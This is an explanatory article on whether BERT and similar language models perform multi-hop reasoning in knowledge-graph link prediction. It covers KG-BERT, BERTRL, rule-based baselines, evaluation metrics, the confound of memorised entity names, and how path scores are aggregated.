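# Can BERT and similar language models do multi-hop reasoning over knowledge graphs?

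## What would count as multi-hop reasoning over a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities, such as people, cities or films, and each link between two nodes is labeled with a relation. A link and the two nodes it connects form a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata are large general-purpose knowledge graphs. WordNet is an older one that covers relations between word meanings. Search engines, question-answering services and recommendation systems use such graphs.

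All of these graphs are incomplete. Niu, Li and Lin (2025), in *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, cite estimates that 75% of the people in Freebase lack a nationality and 60% of the people in DBpedia lack a birthplace. Link prediction is the task of automatically finding facts that are true but missing from the graph. A system scores candidate triples, and a good system ranks true triples above false ones.

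BERT is a language model that Google built for ordinary text and released in 2018. From 2019, researchers adapted it to link prediction, the task of filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph. It is hard to tell whether BERT reasons when it fills in a fact correctly, because a system can often find the right answer without combining any facts.

### A two-hop inference

Take a graph with just two triples, an example from Zha, Chen and Yan (2021), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by BERT*:

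- (Franklin Roosevelt, president of, USA)
- (Washington D.C., capital of, USA)

The graph lacks the triple (Franklin Roosevelt, work at, Washington D.C.), but a reader can infer it by following one known triple from Roosevelt to the USA and another from the USA to Washington, against the direction of the link. Each step is a hop, and the chain of known triples that connects the head of the candidate fact to its tail is a reasoning path. Both triples are necessary because neither contains both Roosevelt and Washington.

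Behind the inference stands a general rule:

(x, president of, y) and (z, capital of, y) → (x, work at, z)

In words, if x is president of y, and z is capital of y, then x works at z. This is a Horn rule, an if-then rule with a single conclusion and conditions joined by "and". The letters are variables that can stand for any entities, so the same rule lets us infer that Roosevelt worked in Washington and that a French president works in Paris.

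It does have exceptions. Bolivia's constitution names Sucre as the capital, but the president works in La Paz. The triples also carry no dates, so the rule places George Washington in Washington D.C., although he governed from New York and Philadelphia. A rule like this one is a tendency, and systems that learn rules from a graph attach a number to each to show how strong the tendency is. Meilicke, Fink and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion*, use a measure called confidence:

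confidence = (cases where the conditions and the conclusion all hold) / (cases where the conditions hold)

Their learned rules cover most of the confidence range. If y is a hypernym of x (a broader term for it), then x is a hyponym of y (a narrower term), with confidence 0.94. If a film has a sequel and a certain person produced the sequel, that person also produced the film, with confidence 0.55. If two celebrities married, they broke up, with confidence 0.08. The hypernym rule is true by definition, so its missing 6% presumably comes from gaps in the data rather than real exceptions. This measure counts a true conclusion as a failure if nobody has entered it in the data.

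So link prediction isn't deduction. Even if a model learns the rule about presidents perfectly, the rule only justifies ranking Washington D.C. near the top of a list.

### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers grade link prediction by how highly a system ranks the correct answer. They hide a true triple, remove one of its entities to make a query such as (Franklin Roosevelt, work at, ?), and have the system score many candidates for the missing entity. The wrong candidates produce negative triples, which are presumed false because the graph does not contain them. The usual "filtered" version of the test excludes from the ranking any other answers that the dataset lists as true, so that a system isn't penalized for placing one correct answer above another.

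Two summary figures recur. Hits@1 is the share of test facts ranked first. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of one divided by the rank of the true fact. Suppose three true facts come out at ranks 1, 3 and 10:

Hits@1 = 1/3 = 0.333

MRR = (1/1 + 1/3 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.478

If the ranks had been 1, 300 and 1,000, Hits@1 would still be 0.333, but MRR would fall to 0.335. MRR gives partial credit when the correct answer ranks below first, but that credit shrinks quickly as the answer moves down the list.

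Neither figure means much without the number of candidates. Zha and colleagues rank each test triple against 50 negatives to save computing time, and they note that scores would be lower against the full set of entities. Random guessing gives a Hits@1 of about 0.02 with 51 candidates and 0.0001 with ten thousand.

### Entities seen and unseen in training

For years the standard method of link prediction was embedding, in which the system learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every entity and relation. TransE, a well-known example, adjusts the vectors until the head's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the tail's vector. An entity added to the graph after training has no vector, so the method can't handle it without more training.

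This is the reason to distinguish two kinds of test. In the transductive setting, every entity in the test also appeared in the training graph. In the inductive setting, the system trains on one graph and then receives another with the same relations but entirely different entities, and it has to predict the second graph's missing links from the links that are there.

Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2020), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, illustrate the difference with basketball players. An embedding can absorb the pattern that people closely tied to the Lakers live in Los Angeles. That helps with another Laker and is useless for Stephen Curry if he is new to the graph. The rule "if x is the spouse of y, and y lives in z, then x lives in z" carries over to him at once. An inductive test thus removes one way of succeeding without a rule, namely having learned something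 about the particular entities from the training graph. (Teru and colleagues also built the inductive datasets that much later work uses, by sampling pieces of existing graphs.)

### Two methods that use no language

Researchers often compare BERT with two systems that work in the inductive setting and never receive the names of entities as text.

RuleN, by Meilicke and colleagues, looks for path rules directly. For a target relation such as "work at", it samples known triples and, for each one, searches for every other path between the two entities, up to a set length. It turns each path into a candidate rule by replacing the entities with variables. To estimate the rule's confidence, it samples cases where the conditions hold and counts how often the conclusion also holds. Sampling can miss rare rules. A rule that accounts for 1% of a relation's triples has a 63.4% chance of turning up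 in a sample of 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

RuleN gives each candidate answer the confidence of the strongest rule that supports it, and breaks ties by the number of supporting rules. Meilicke and colleagues tried combining confidences by multiplication and got worse predictions, because rules overlap and this counts the same evidence twice. RuleN also learns some rules that involve no path, such as one that predicts, with confidence 0.64, that any person's language is English. This guess is useful, so even a rule-based system can answer some queries correctly without any hops. Rule mining remains an active field, and *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026) examines AnyBURL, a later system that generalises from random walks through the graph.

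GraIL, by Teru and colleagues, replaces explicit rules with a graph neural network, which passes numerical messages along links. To score a candidate triple, it extracts the part of the graph that lies on short paths between the two entities and labels each node with its distances from the head and the tail. In the Roosevelt example, Roosevelt gets (0, 1), Washington D.C. gets (1, 0), and the USA, one step from both, gets (1, 1). Over several rounds, the network combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours, in a way that depends on the relation along each link, and then turns the result into a score. It is trained to score true triples higher than triples with a randomly replaced entity.

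Teru and colleagues proved that for any path rule, some setting of GraIL's parameters gives a non-zero score exactly when the rule's conditions hold. This shows that the network can represent such rules, but not that it will learn them in training. It can also learn cruder regularities in the shape of the graph.

Neither RuleN nor GraIL has any information about meaning. Both treat "president of" as an arbitrary label, unrelated to "head of state of".

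### What BERT adds

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) takes text as input and splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. A common word is one token, while a rarer name like Marais breaks into two. Each token starts as a vector that reflects the word piece, its position and which of two text segments it belongs to.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller model, BERT-base. The core of every layer is self-attention, which updates each token's vector with information from the others:

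new vector for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q, k and v are three vectors that the layer computes from each token's current vector, and d is the number of entries in q. The product qᵢ · kⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i, and the softmax turns these measures into positive weights that add up to one. BERT-base runs twelve of these operations in parallel in each layer. BERT uses the text on both sides of each token, whereas GPT, the comparable model from OpenAI, used only the text before it.

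This might support a two-hop inference. If both Roosevelt triples are in the input, the "USA" in one can use information from the "USA" in the other, and a later layer can carry the result to the tokens for Roosevelt and Washington. The architecture permits this, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model does it.

BERT's initial training, called pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to restore the originals from the surrounding text, which makes BERT a masked language model. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. Storing some facts helps a model fill the gaps in millions of sentences like "Roosevelt was president of the ___", even though storing facts was not an explicit goal of the training.

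Every BERT input starts with a marker called CLS, and BERT's final vector at that position, the CLS vector, is used as a summary of the whole input for classification. It becomes a useful summary only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. For link prediction, the examples are true and negative triples written as text. A small new layer turns the CLS vector into a probability that the triple is true, and fine-tuning adjusts both that layer and all of BERT's existing parameters (110 million in BERT-base).

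Pre-training complicates the inductive setting. Roosevelt may be missing from the training graph, but BERT may have learned about him from Wikipedia during pre-training, whereas RuleN and GraIL have no prior information about an unseen entity. An inductive test on real names therefore cannot by itself show that BERT has learned a rule.

### Memory, association or rule

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT gives (Franklin Roosevelt, work at, Washington D.C.) a high score. It may have stored the fact during pre-training. It may have learned to associate the names, because Roosevelt and Washington often appear together in text and American-looking names go with American cities. Or it may have combined the two triples by a rule that would work for any president. The model has made a two-hop inference only in the third case, but the score looks the same in all three.

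The obvious way to test whether a model remembers a fact is to ask for it without supplying a graph. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned triples into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly BERT ranked the right word without fine-tuning. The larger BERT model did about as well as a knowledge base that a conventional system had extracted from text known to contain the facts. Because the input contains no premises, the model can't get the right answer by reading a path through a graph.

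It can come from the name, though. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native language of French-speaking actors. For Jean Marais it answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, it answered Italian. To measure the effect they deleted questions whose subject gave the answer away, in two passes:

| Questions | BERT-base, Hits@1 (%) |
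|---|---|
| All | 29.2 |
| Without answers contained in the subject's name ("Apple Watch", made by Apple) | 22.3 |
| Also without names that BERT itself links to the right language, city or country | 20.2 |

Such a filter is imprecise, because it deletes the question about Jean Marais's native language even if BERT had stored the answer. But when Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector learned from Wikipedia for that person or thing, deleting the same questions lowered the score only from 29.1 to 28.2. The deleted questions were not much easier than the rest for a model that couldn't see the names, so most of BERT's drop in score seems to come from losing questions with helpful names.

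A more drastic test changes the names in the graph but keeps every link. Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023), in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, shuffled the names of entities and relations in some versions of their data and replaced them with random strings in others. TransE, which uses no text, scores the same on all these versions, so it serves as a baseline. The four language-model systems in the study lost accuracy once the entity names changed. On Wikidata5m, the largest dataset, where only one of the four could run, pre-training gave a significant advantage only while names and descriptions were intact. Sakai and colleagues still concluded that pre-training supplies some ability to infer links, but attributed most of the improvement to the text of the names and descriptions.

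Renaming can also make a model seem less capable than it is. In the same study, one system learned less well from shuffled names when it started with its pre-trained weights than with random weights, apparently because the old associations interfered with the new facts. The newer *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) avoids this conflict by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before pre-training, so the model has little chance to attach facts to them.

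To show that a model is applying a rule, a test needs entities the model has never seen and must check that the answer depends on the relations between them. Suppose the model is told that an invented person is president of an invented country, and that an invented city is the country's capital. The model should give the city a high score as the president's workplace. If changing only "capital of" to "port in" barely changes the score, the score did not come from the rule. Another approach is to train a model entirely on invented facts. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) did this in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, training BERT from scratch and holding back facts that followed from others by rule.

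### Facts in the input and facts in the weights

The premises for a genuine two-hop inference may be in the model's input, as text it processes along with the candidate triple, or in its weights, the parameters set by training. If they are in the weights, the model has to recall both facts and combine them. Zha and colleagues make this distinction between their system, BERTRL, which retrieves a reasoning path from the graph for each candidate, and an earlier system that fine-tunes BERT on triples alone and so has to store the graph in its weights.

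Multi-hop questions are much harder when a model must recall the facts than when the prompt supplies them, and not only for BERT. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested current open models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, which takes one hop from the film to its director and another to the year. The models had to answer directly, with no written reasoning. In one condition, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with sixteen decoy chains that used the same relations. In the other, the prompt contained no facts, and the researchers kept only questions whose single-hop parts the model could answer separately. The three models in the comparison answered 100% of two-hop questions correctly with the facts in the prompt, and between 37% and 64% from memory.

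The models had every fact they needed in both conditions, and they could chain two facts when both were in the prompt. A model may therefore fail to combine facts stored in its weights but succeed when they are in the input, so a result in one setting doesn't establish what the model can do in the other. A fair test of BERT has to specify whether the premises are in the weights or the input before testing whether the model can connect them with a rule.

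## What can BERT judge from the names in a fact alone?

KG-BERT, released in 2019, was apparently the first system to score triples with a pre-trained model like BERT. It takes the text of one candidate triple and returns a probability that the triple is true. It receives no neighbouring facts or reasoning path, so the score can depend only on the words of the triple and what the model learned in training. Any system that adds a reasoning path has to beat this baseline to show that the path helps.

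### Scoring one triple

*KG-BERT* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2020) represents each triple as a single string. The string starts with the CLS marker, followed by the text of the head, the name of the relation and the text of the tail, with a separator after each of the three. The head and tail share one segment vector and the relation has the other, which distinguishes entity words from relation words.

KG-BERT can represent each entity in (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.) by its name or by a description, such as "Apple Inc. is an American multinational technology company". Yao and colleagues used names for UMLS, a small medical graph, dictionary definitions for WN18RR, a subset of WordNet, and short prose descriptions for FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase. Because KG-BERT works from text, it can score facts about entities missing from its training graph.

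The CLS vector has 768 entries, and the layer that turns it into a probability p that the triple is true has 1,536 weights. Fine-tuning reduces a loss:

loss = −log p, for a true triple

loss = −log(1 − p), for a negative triple

If p is 0.9, a true triple costs 0.105 and a negative one costs 2.303, so the model pays heavily for confident mistakes.

The graph contains only true triples, so Yao and colleagues made negative ones by replacing the head or tail with a random entity and discarding any result that was already among the true triples. For link prediction, they used five negatives per true triple, which worked best of the four numbers they tried.

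Random replacement makes most negatives easy to reject. If a random entity replaces Apple Inc. in (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.), the result is likely to be something like (Steve Jobs, founded, Portugal). A model can reject that from the types alone, because people found companies, not countries. It rarely has to choose between Apple and Microsoft, so training rewards knowledge of types far more often than knowledge of who founded what.

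### One model run per candidate

To answer the query (Steve Jobs, founded, ?), KG-BERT puts every entity in the graph into the empty place, scores each of the resulting triples and sorts them. FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities, so one query takes about 14,541 runs of a 12-layer model. The test set has 20,466 triples, and each gives two queries, one with the head hidden and one with the tail hidden:

20,466 × 2 × 14,541 ≈ 595 million runs

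Filtering out other known answers lowers the total slightly. A machine would have to score about 230 triples a second to finish in 30 days. *Knowledge Base Completion Meets Transfer Learning* (Kocijan and Lukasiewicz, 2021) cites a note by Yao and colleagues which reports that the actual evaluation took over a month. None of the other models evaluated in that paper needed more than a couple of minutes. An embedding method such as TransE needs only simple arithmetic on stored vectors to score a triple.

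Putting the head, relation and tail through BERT together takes a lot of compute because each candidate tail needs its own run. OKGIT, a system from 2021, needs far fewer runs because it uses BERT only on the head and relation, then compares candidate tails with a model that takes less compute. But this means BERT never processes the words of the tail alongside those of the head.

### The original results

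For link prediction, Yao and colleagues reported mean rank (the average position of the correct entity) and Hits@10 (how often the correct entity ranked in the top ten), but not Hits@1 or MRR.

| Dataset | Measure | KG-BERT | Best of the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | Mean rank (lower is better) | 97 | 2,365 (TransE) |
| WN18RR | Hits@10 | 52.4% | 57.1% (RotatE) |
| FB15k-237 | Mean rank | 153 | 177 (RotatE) |
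| FB15k-237 | Hits@10 | 42.0% | 53.3% (RotatE) |
| UMLS | Mean rank | 1.47 | 1.71 (TransD) |
| UMLS | Hits@10 | 99.0% | 99.5% (TransH) |

The other systems in the table are all embedding methods. KG-BERT has the best mean rank on every dataset and never the best Hits@10.

The two measures diverge because a few very low rankings can greatly worsen a mean rank. If a system ranks 99 correct answers first and the hundredth at 40,000, its mean rank is about 401. KG-BERT seldom ranks a correct answer that low. Yao and colleagues think that the related meanings of the entity and relation texts keep the correct answer from falling far down the list, but that the model fails to place some close neighbours in the top ten because it lacks the graph structure.

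Knowing only what type of thing the answer is could plausibly account for KG-BERT's impressive mean rank of 153 on FB15k-237, but something more specific has to account for many of its top-ten answers. Suppose 300 of the dataset's 14,541 entities have the right type, and a model ranks those 300 in random order above everything else. Its mean rank would be about 150, slightly better than KG-BERT's, but its Hits@10 would be 3.3%, compared with KG-BERT's 42.0%. The number 300 is invented, and type knowledge would do better on Hits@10 for relations that have only a handful of possible answers.

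KG-BERT beat every other system in the comparison on an easier task, judging single triples true or false. It reached 93.5% accuracy on WN11, another subset of WordNet, where the next best system had 88.9%. On FB13, a subset of Freebase, it led by only 90.4% to 90.0%. When Yao and colleagues cut the FB13 training data to 5% of its original size, or roughly 16,000 triples, KG-BERT still got 88.1%, while TransE got 81.5% with all of the data. KG-BERT was trained on so little of the graph that most of its accuracy must have come from pre-training and from the descriptions in its input.

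### Where the answers can come from

Some of the facts were in BERT's pre-training text. Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2020), in *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT*, had the larger BERT model complete sentences such as "The capital of Japan is ___" without fine-tuning. It gave the right city for Japan, France, Australia and the US, but for Brazil it gave Santos, a Brazilian city that isn't the capital. It was less reliable on other facts, giving yellow as the color of carrots and white as the color of tomatoes.

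Bouraoui and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a pair of words stands in a given relation, using sentences from Wikipedia as templates. They tested each true pair alongside five negatives, two of which normally combined a head with the wrong tail from the same relation, such as Rome and France for "capital of". A model that relied only on types would accept the true pair and both of those negatives. Its precision would be 1/3 and its recall 1, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 50%. BERT scored 89.5% on world capitals, so it had stored many of the actual pairs. The better of two methods based on word vectors scored 78.1%.

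Retrieving these facts depended on the wording. With the single hand-written template "* is the capital of *", F1 fell to 51.4%, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the full method combined 100 templates. KG-BERT's input is even terser, but fine-tuning on thousands of triples gives the model a chance to adapt to the format.

In other cases the input itself contains the answer. Yao and colleagues show a WN18RR triple in which "note" is a hypernym of "twenty dollar bill". The model receives the definitions "a United States bill worth 20 dollars" and "a piece of paper money". Anyone who knows English can tell from these that the first is a kind of the second, without a graph or having seen the pair before. In a late layer of the fine-tuned model, the CLS position gave high attention weights to "paper" and "money" and lower ones to "united" and "states". This is consistent with the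 model using the definitions, but it is one example, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that a word determined the score. Descriptions of people can be even more direct, such as one that begins "Steven Paul Jobs was an American business magnate", which states his nationality and occupation.

Names alone also carry information. A first name and a surname suggest a person, and "Inc." marks a company. A name can also hint at a particular answer. For example, BERT gave a French actor the wrong native language because the actor's surname sounded Italian.

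Fine-tuning may also store the graph's known triples in KG-BERT's weights, which would give it another source of information for judging a fact. Kassner and colleagues used invented facts to test whether BERT can also combine facts stored this way.

### Was it worth the cost?

Kocijan and Lukasiewicz wrote in 2021 that language-model pre-training "hardly justifies the enormous computational cost", and called KG-BERT "completely impractical for link prediction". KG-BERT did worse than smaller models on most measures. ConvE, a small convolutional network that Kocijan and Lukasiewicz trained without any text, had a Hits@10 of 50.4% on FB15k-237, against KG-BERT's 42.0%. They made an exception for KG-BERT's mean rank on WN18RR, which they called remarkable.

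Their own method still uses text. It builds an entity's vector from the words of its name with a small recurrent network, which they first train on 30 million facts that software had extracted from Wikipedia. On ReVerb20K, a small collection of facts in free wording, their best model reached an MRR of 0.417, compared with 0.359 for OKGIT, which uses BERT.

Kocijan and Lukasiewicz also tested some models on ReVerb20K before any training on that dataset. For one model, the Wikipedia facts improved the mean rank from 4,862 to 1,486 but raised MRR only from 0.001 to 0.012. They describe this as "approximate knowledge". KG-BERT's results on WN18RR show a similar pattern. The likely reason in both cases is that general knowledge from text moves the right answer up the list without necessarily putting it at the top.

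The verdict on cost holds for KG-BERT's design. The verdict on accuracy has aged less well, at least for WordNet. Li, Ding and Xie (2025), in *DuetGraph*, compare their own system, which uses only the graph, with SimKGC and MoCoKGC, two later systems built on BERT-base:

| System | Input | WN18RR, Hits@1 (%) | FB15k-237, Hits@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimKGC | Text | 58.5 | 24.9 |
| MoCoKGC | Text | 66.5 | 29.6 |
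| DuetGraph | Graph only | 54.2 | 36.1 |

The text systems do better than the others on WordNet, which is a dictionary, but worse on the encyclopedia. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that WordNet records relations between word meanings, which a language model learns from any large body of text. The other is that BERT had already seen the test material.

### Had BERT already seen WN18RR?

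Li and colleagues tried to estimate how many of the entity texts in WN18RR were in BERT's pre-training data. They borrowed a method from earlier work on large language models. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens the model gives the lowest probability, say the lowest 10%. If the average exceeds a threshold, meaning that even these tokens are fairly predictable, the method classifies the text as probably seen in pre-training.

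The method flagged 70.11% of the entity texts with the hardest 10% of tokens, 77.46% with 20%, 82.60% with 50%, and 81.92% with 60%. Li and colleagues conclude that there is significant potential for data leakage.

These figures are weak evidence. Li and colleagues give neither the threshold nor an error rate, and they report no control, such as running the method on definitions written after BERT's release. BERT can easily predict a phrase like "a piece of paper money" because it is ordinary English, even if the phrase was not in its training data. The books and Wikipedia articles in BERT's pre-training data are also unlikely to contain four fifths of WordNet's definitions word for word.

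The small drop at the end is also odd. Adding easier tokens to the average can only raise it, so with a fixed threshold the share of flagged texts could not fall from the 50% setting to the 60% setting. The threshold presumably changed between settings. Li and colleagues also don't describe how they computed the probabilities, which matters because the probability BERT gives a token depends on which other tokens are hidden at the same time.

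The estimate covers entity texts, not test facts, so even a perfect detector would not show whether BERT had seen the facts themselves. BERT could have seen both definitions from the banknote example many times without ever reading that a twenty-dollar bill is a kind of note. Leakage would be damaging only if the pre-training text stated the relation between the two entities, and nobody measured that here.

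### Changing the names

Removing familiar names is a more direct test of how much a model relies on them. Two studies from 2026 do this with generative language models that answer questions rather than BERT.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. The researchers made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places and organisations with invented ones and changing the dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that events stayed in order and the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. The model gets the same questions about the real and fictitious versions, with all the evidence in its input, so only the familiarity of the content changes.

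All nine models in the study did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, they lost between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. The losses were largest, from 7.4 to 15.7 points, on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30% over all questions.

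Familiar content helped the models in some way other than letting them recall the real answer and ignore the document, though Tighidet and colleagues don't establish how. They counted how often a wrong answer about a fictitious article matched the true answer about the real one. For reasoning questions, the rate was between 1.0% and 3.2%, depending on the model. It stayed about as low when they kept the real names and changed only dates and numbers, which should have made recall more likely.

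*Knowledgeless Language Models* replaces names with placeholders earlier, in pre-training. Each placeholder consists of a type and a number, such as PERSON184, and a name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document. For each model trained on such text, the researchers trained a second model with the same architecture on the same amount of original text. They then fine-tuned and tested both. The results below are for models with 1.7 billion parameters, pre-trained on 20 billion tokens. LAMA is the fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages.

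| Test | Pre-trained on real names (%) | Pre-trained on placeholders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, with supporting text | 49.8 | 56.7 |

The placeholder model could recall almost nothing, but it was better at finding answers in a text. The software that replaced real names with placeholders missed 10 to 13% of them. The tests also gave one model placeholders and the other real names, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. However, the researchers report that the trends held when they varied the anonymisation at test time.

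The models in *MemoReason* were trained on real names and did worse when tested on invented ones. In the other study, hiding names behind placeholders helped, but those models saw the same kind of placeholder in training and testing. If models do best with the kind of names they were trained on, the two results are consistent, and some of the loss in *MemoReason* reflects unfamiliar input rather than an inability to reason.

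KG-BERT gets no evidence in its input, so the closest parallel is the "from memory" rows of the table, where a model without name-linked knowledge had almost no information to use. A path-reading model gets evidence, but familiar names may help it use that evidence, so a good score on real names can overstate how well it has learned the rule. Swapping the names only at test time could understate how well it has learned the rule. A fair test would also fine-tune the model on the altered names.

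Typed placeholders such as "person 12" and "city 7" would suit link prediction because they hide an entity's identity but show its type. Fine-tuning KG-BERT on FB15k-237 once with placeholders in both the names and descriptions, and once with the real text, would show how much of its 42.0% depends on recognizing the entities. Nobody seems to have run this test on KG-BERT or any other BERT link predictor. The renaming study by Sakai and colleagues comes closest, but its shuffled names suggest the wrong type and its random strings suggest no type, so the drop in accuracy combines the effects of hiding types and hiding identities.

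## How are reasoning paths turned into text that BERT can score?

BERTRL gives BERT a candidate triple together with a reasoning path, which is a chain of links between the triple's two entities in the graph. An ordinary search algorithm finds the paths, and BERT only judges whether a path supports the triple. Zha and colleagues describe KG-BERT, which receives the triple alone, as the special case in which the path is empty.

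### Building the input

To score a candidate such as (Franklin Roosevelt, work at, Washington D.C.), BERTRL works through these steps:

1. Hide the candidate triple if the graph contains it. This matters in training, where the true examples come from the graph itself.
2. Find the paths of up to three links between the head and the tail, following links in either direction.
3. In training, keep at most three of these paths, taking shorter ones first.
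4. Write the candidate as a question and one path as its context.
5. Run BERT on that text to get a probability that the candidate is true.
6. Repeat for the other paths and keep the highest probability.

For the Roosevelt candidate, the question is "Franklin Roosevelt work at what? Is the correct answer Washington D.C.?" The context, which follows a separator, is "Franklin Roosevelt president of USA; Washington D.C. capital of USA". Each triple keeps its stored direction, so the second one starts with Washington D.C. even though the path from Roosevelt reaches USA first.

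Zha and colleagues chose the question form because it is closer to natural language, which should make better use of what BERT learned in pre-training. But the wording may not matter much. In *Multi-Aspect Explainable Inductive Relation Prediction by Sentence Transformer* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues tried a similar question with another pre-trained model and found that it did no better than names joined by semicolons.

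BERTRL uses only the names of entities and relations, whereas KG-BERT could also use descriptions. Zha and colleagues left descriptions out because they often contain the missing entity. For example, a model that finds "Washington" in a description of Roosevelt can extract the answer from the text without using the graph.

A path can have from one to three links. If the graph contains (Franklin Roosevelt, lived in, Washington D.C.), that link alone is a path, and it is considered first because shorter paths take priority. BERT can then get the answer right by learning that people tend to work where they live, without combining any facts. A correct answer from BERTRL therefore does not always involve multi-hop inference, even when the path determined the score.

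### Scoring a candidate

As in KG-BERT, a small layer on top of the CLS vector produces the probability. Let ρ stand for a path from h to t, and let y = 1 mean that the triple is true. Then

score(h, r, t) = max over ρ of p(y = 1 | h, r, t, ρ)

Suppose the query is (Franklin Roosevelt, work at, ?) and the graph also has facts about Roosevelt's cousin Theodore and his party. The scores below are invented.

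| Candidate | Path | Path score |
|---|---|---|
| Washington D.C. | Franklin Roosevelt president of USA; Washington D.C. capital of USA | 0.92 |
| Washington D.C. | Franklin Roosevelt cousin of Theodore Roosevelt; Theodore Roosevelt work at Washington D.C. | 0.61 |
| Washington D.C. | Franklin Roosevelt cousin of Theodore Roosevelt; Theodore Roosevelt president of USA; Washington D.C. capital of USA | 0.55 |
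| Chicago | Franklin Roosevelt president of USA; Chicago located in USA | 0.30 |
| Chicago | Franklin Roosevelt member of Democratic Party; Democratic Party held convention in Chicago | 0.20 |
| Paris | None | Fixed minimum |

Washington D.C. ranks first with a score of 0.92, followed by Chicago with 0.30 and Paris with the minimum score. BERTRL also uses the highest-scoring path as its explanation for the answer.

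### What the maximum leaves out

One good path is enough for a high score, so Washington would still score 0.92 if both paths through Theodore scored 0.01. This makes sense because most paths between two entities are irrelevant to the fact in question, and an average would penalize a true answer for having many of them.

The price is that weak paths never add up. Rule-based systems such as RuleN face the same problem, and Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023), in *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, work through an example. Three rules predict that Anna works for Google. She interned there (confidence 0.64), she studied in the town where Google is located (0.44), and her university cooperates with Google (0.41). The maximum is 0.64. The main alternative, called noisy-or, treats the rules as independent:

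score = 1 − (1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.44)(1 − 0.41) = 0.88

Betz and colleagues proved that the maximum is the correct probability if the rules overlap as much as their confidences allow, meaning that the strongest rule is right whenever a weaker one is. Noisy-or is correct if the rules are independent. Real rules fall somewhere between these two cases. For example, a university is more likely to cooperate with a company in its own town, so Anna's second and third rules partly repeat each other.

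They compared several methods on the same sets of rules, which AnyBURL had learned:

| Method | FB15k-237, MRR | WN18RR, MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.321 | 0.482 |
| Maximum, with ties broken by the next-strongest rules | 0.331 | 0.497 |
| Noisy-or over all rules | 0.333 | 0.446 |
| Noisy-or over the five strongest rules | 0.347 | 0.499 |

For rules, then, the plain maximum discards some useful evidence, but adding up everything can be worse.

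Taking the maximum is probably easier to justify in BERTRL than with rules, because BERTRL's path scores share more evidence than rule confidences do. Every input to BERT for the Washington candidate includes the same question and the same two names. If the names alone lead BERT to score the pairing of Roosevelt and Washington higher, all three path scores rise, and noisy-or would count the same evidence three times.

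Even so, taking the maximum favors candidates with many paths, because each extra path is another chance for a mistakenly high score. Suppose an irrelevant path has a 2% chance of scoring above 0.9, independently of the others. A wrong candidate with two such paths has a 4% chance of a score that high, and one with twenty has a 33% chance.

The maximum also ignores evidence against a fact. For the candidate (Maria, married to, Paul), one path might show that both live in Leeds, which BERT scores at 0.40, and another that they have the same mother, which BERT scores at 0.01. A person who saw both paths would reject the candidate, but BERTRL's score stays at 0.40. Noisy-or doesn't fix this, because another path can only raise the score, here to 0.406.

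Zha and colleagues left more sophisticated ways of combining paths to future work. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) calls picking the best path "brittle when several explanations are plausible" and proposes a softer rule:

E = −τ log Σ ω exp(−e/τ)

Here e is a path's energy, which is low when the path fits the claim, and ω is the path's weight. The weights sum to one. The temperature τ controls how much paths other than the best one count. As τ approaches zero, E approaches the energy of the best path, which corresponds to BERTRL's maximum.

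If each path's energy is the negative logarithm of its BERTRL score and all paths have equal weight, the formula at τ = 1 amounts to averaging the path scores. The score for Maria and Paul's marriage falls from 0.40 to about 0.21, as it should, but the score for Washington also falls, from 0.92 to 0.69, because two of its paths provide little evidence for or against it. A formula that uses only the scores cannot distinguish a path that contradicts the fact from an irrelevant one unless BERT scores them differently. A model that receives both of Maria and Paul's paths in one input could, in principle, infer that siblings who live in the same town are not married.

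### Candidates with no path

When the search finds no path, BERTRL gives the candidate triple a fixed minimum score without running BERT. It could instead have scored the triple from its names, as KG-BERT does, but Zha and colleagues also leave triples without a path out of the training data, so the model is not fine-tuned on questions with an empty context.

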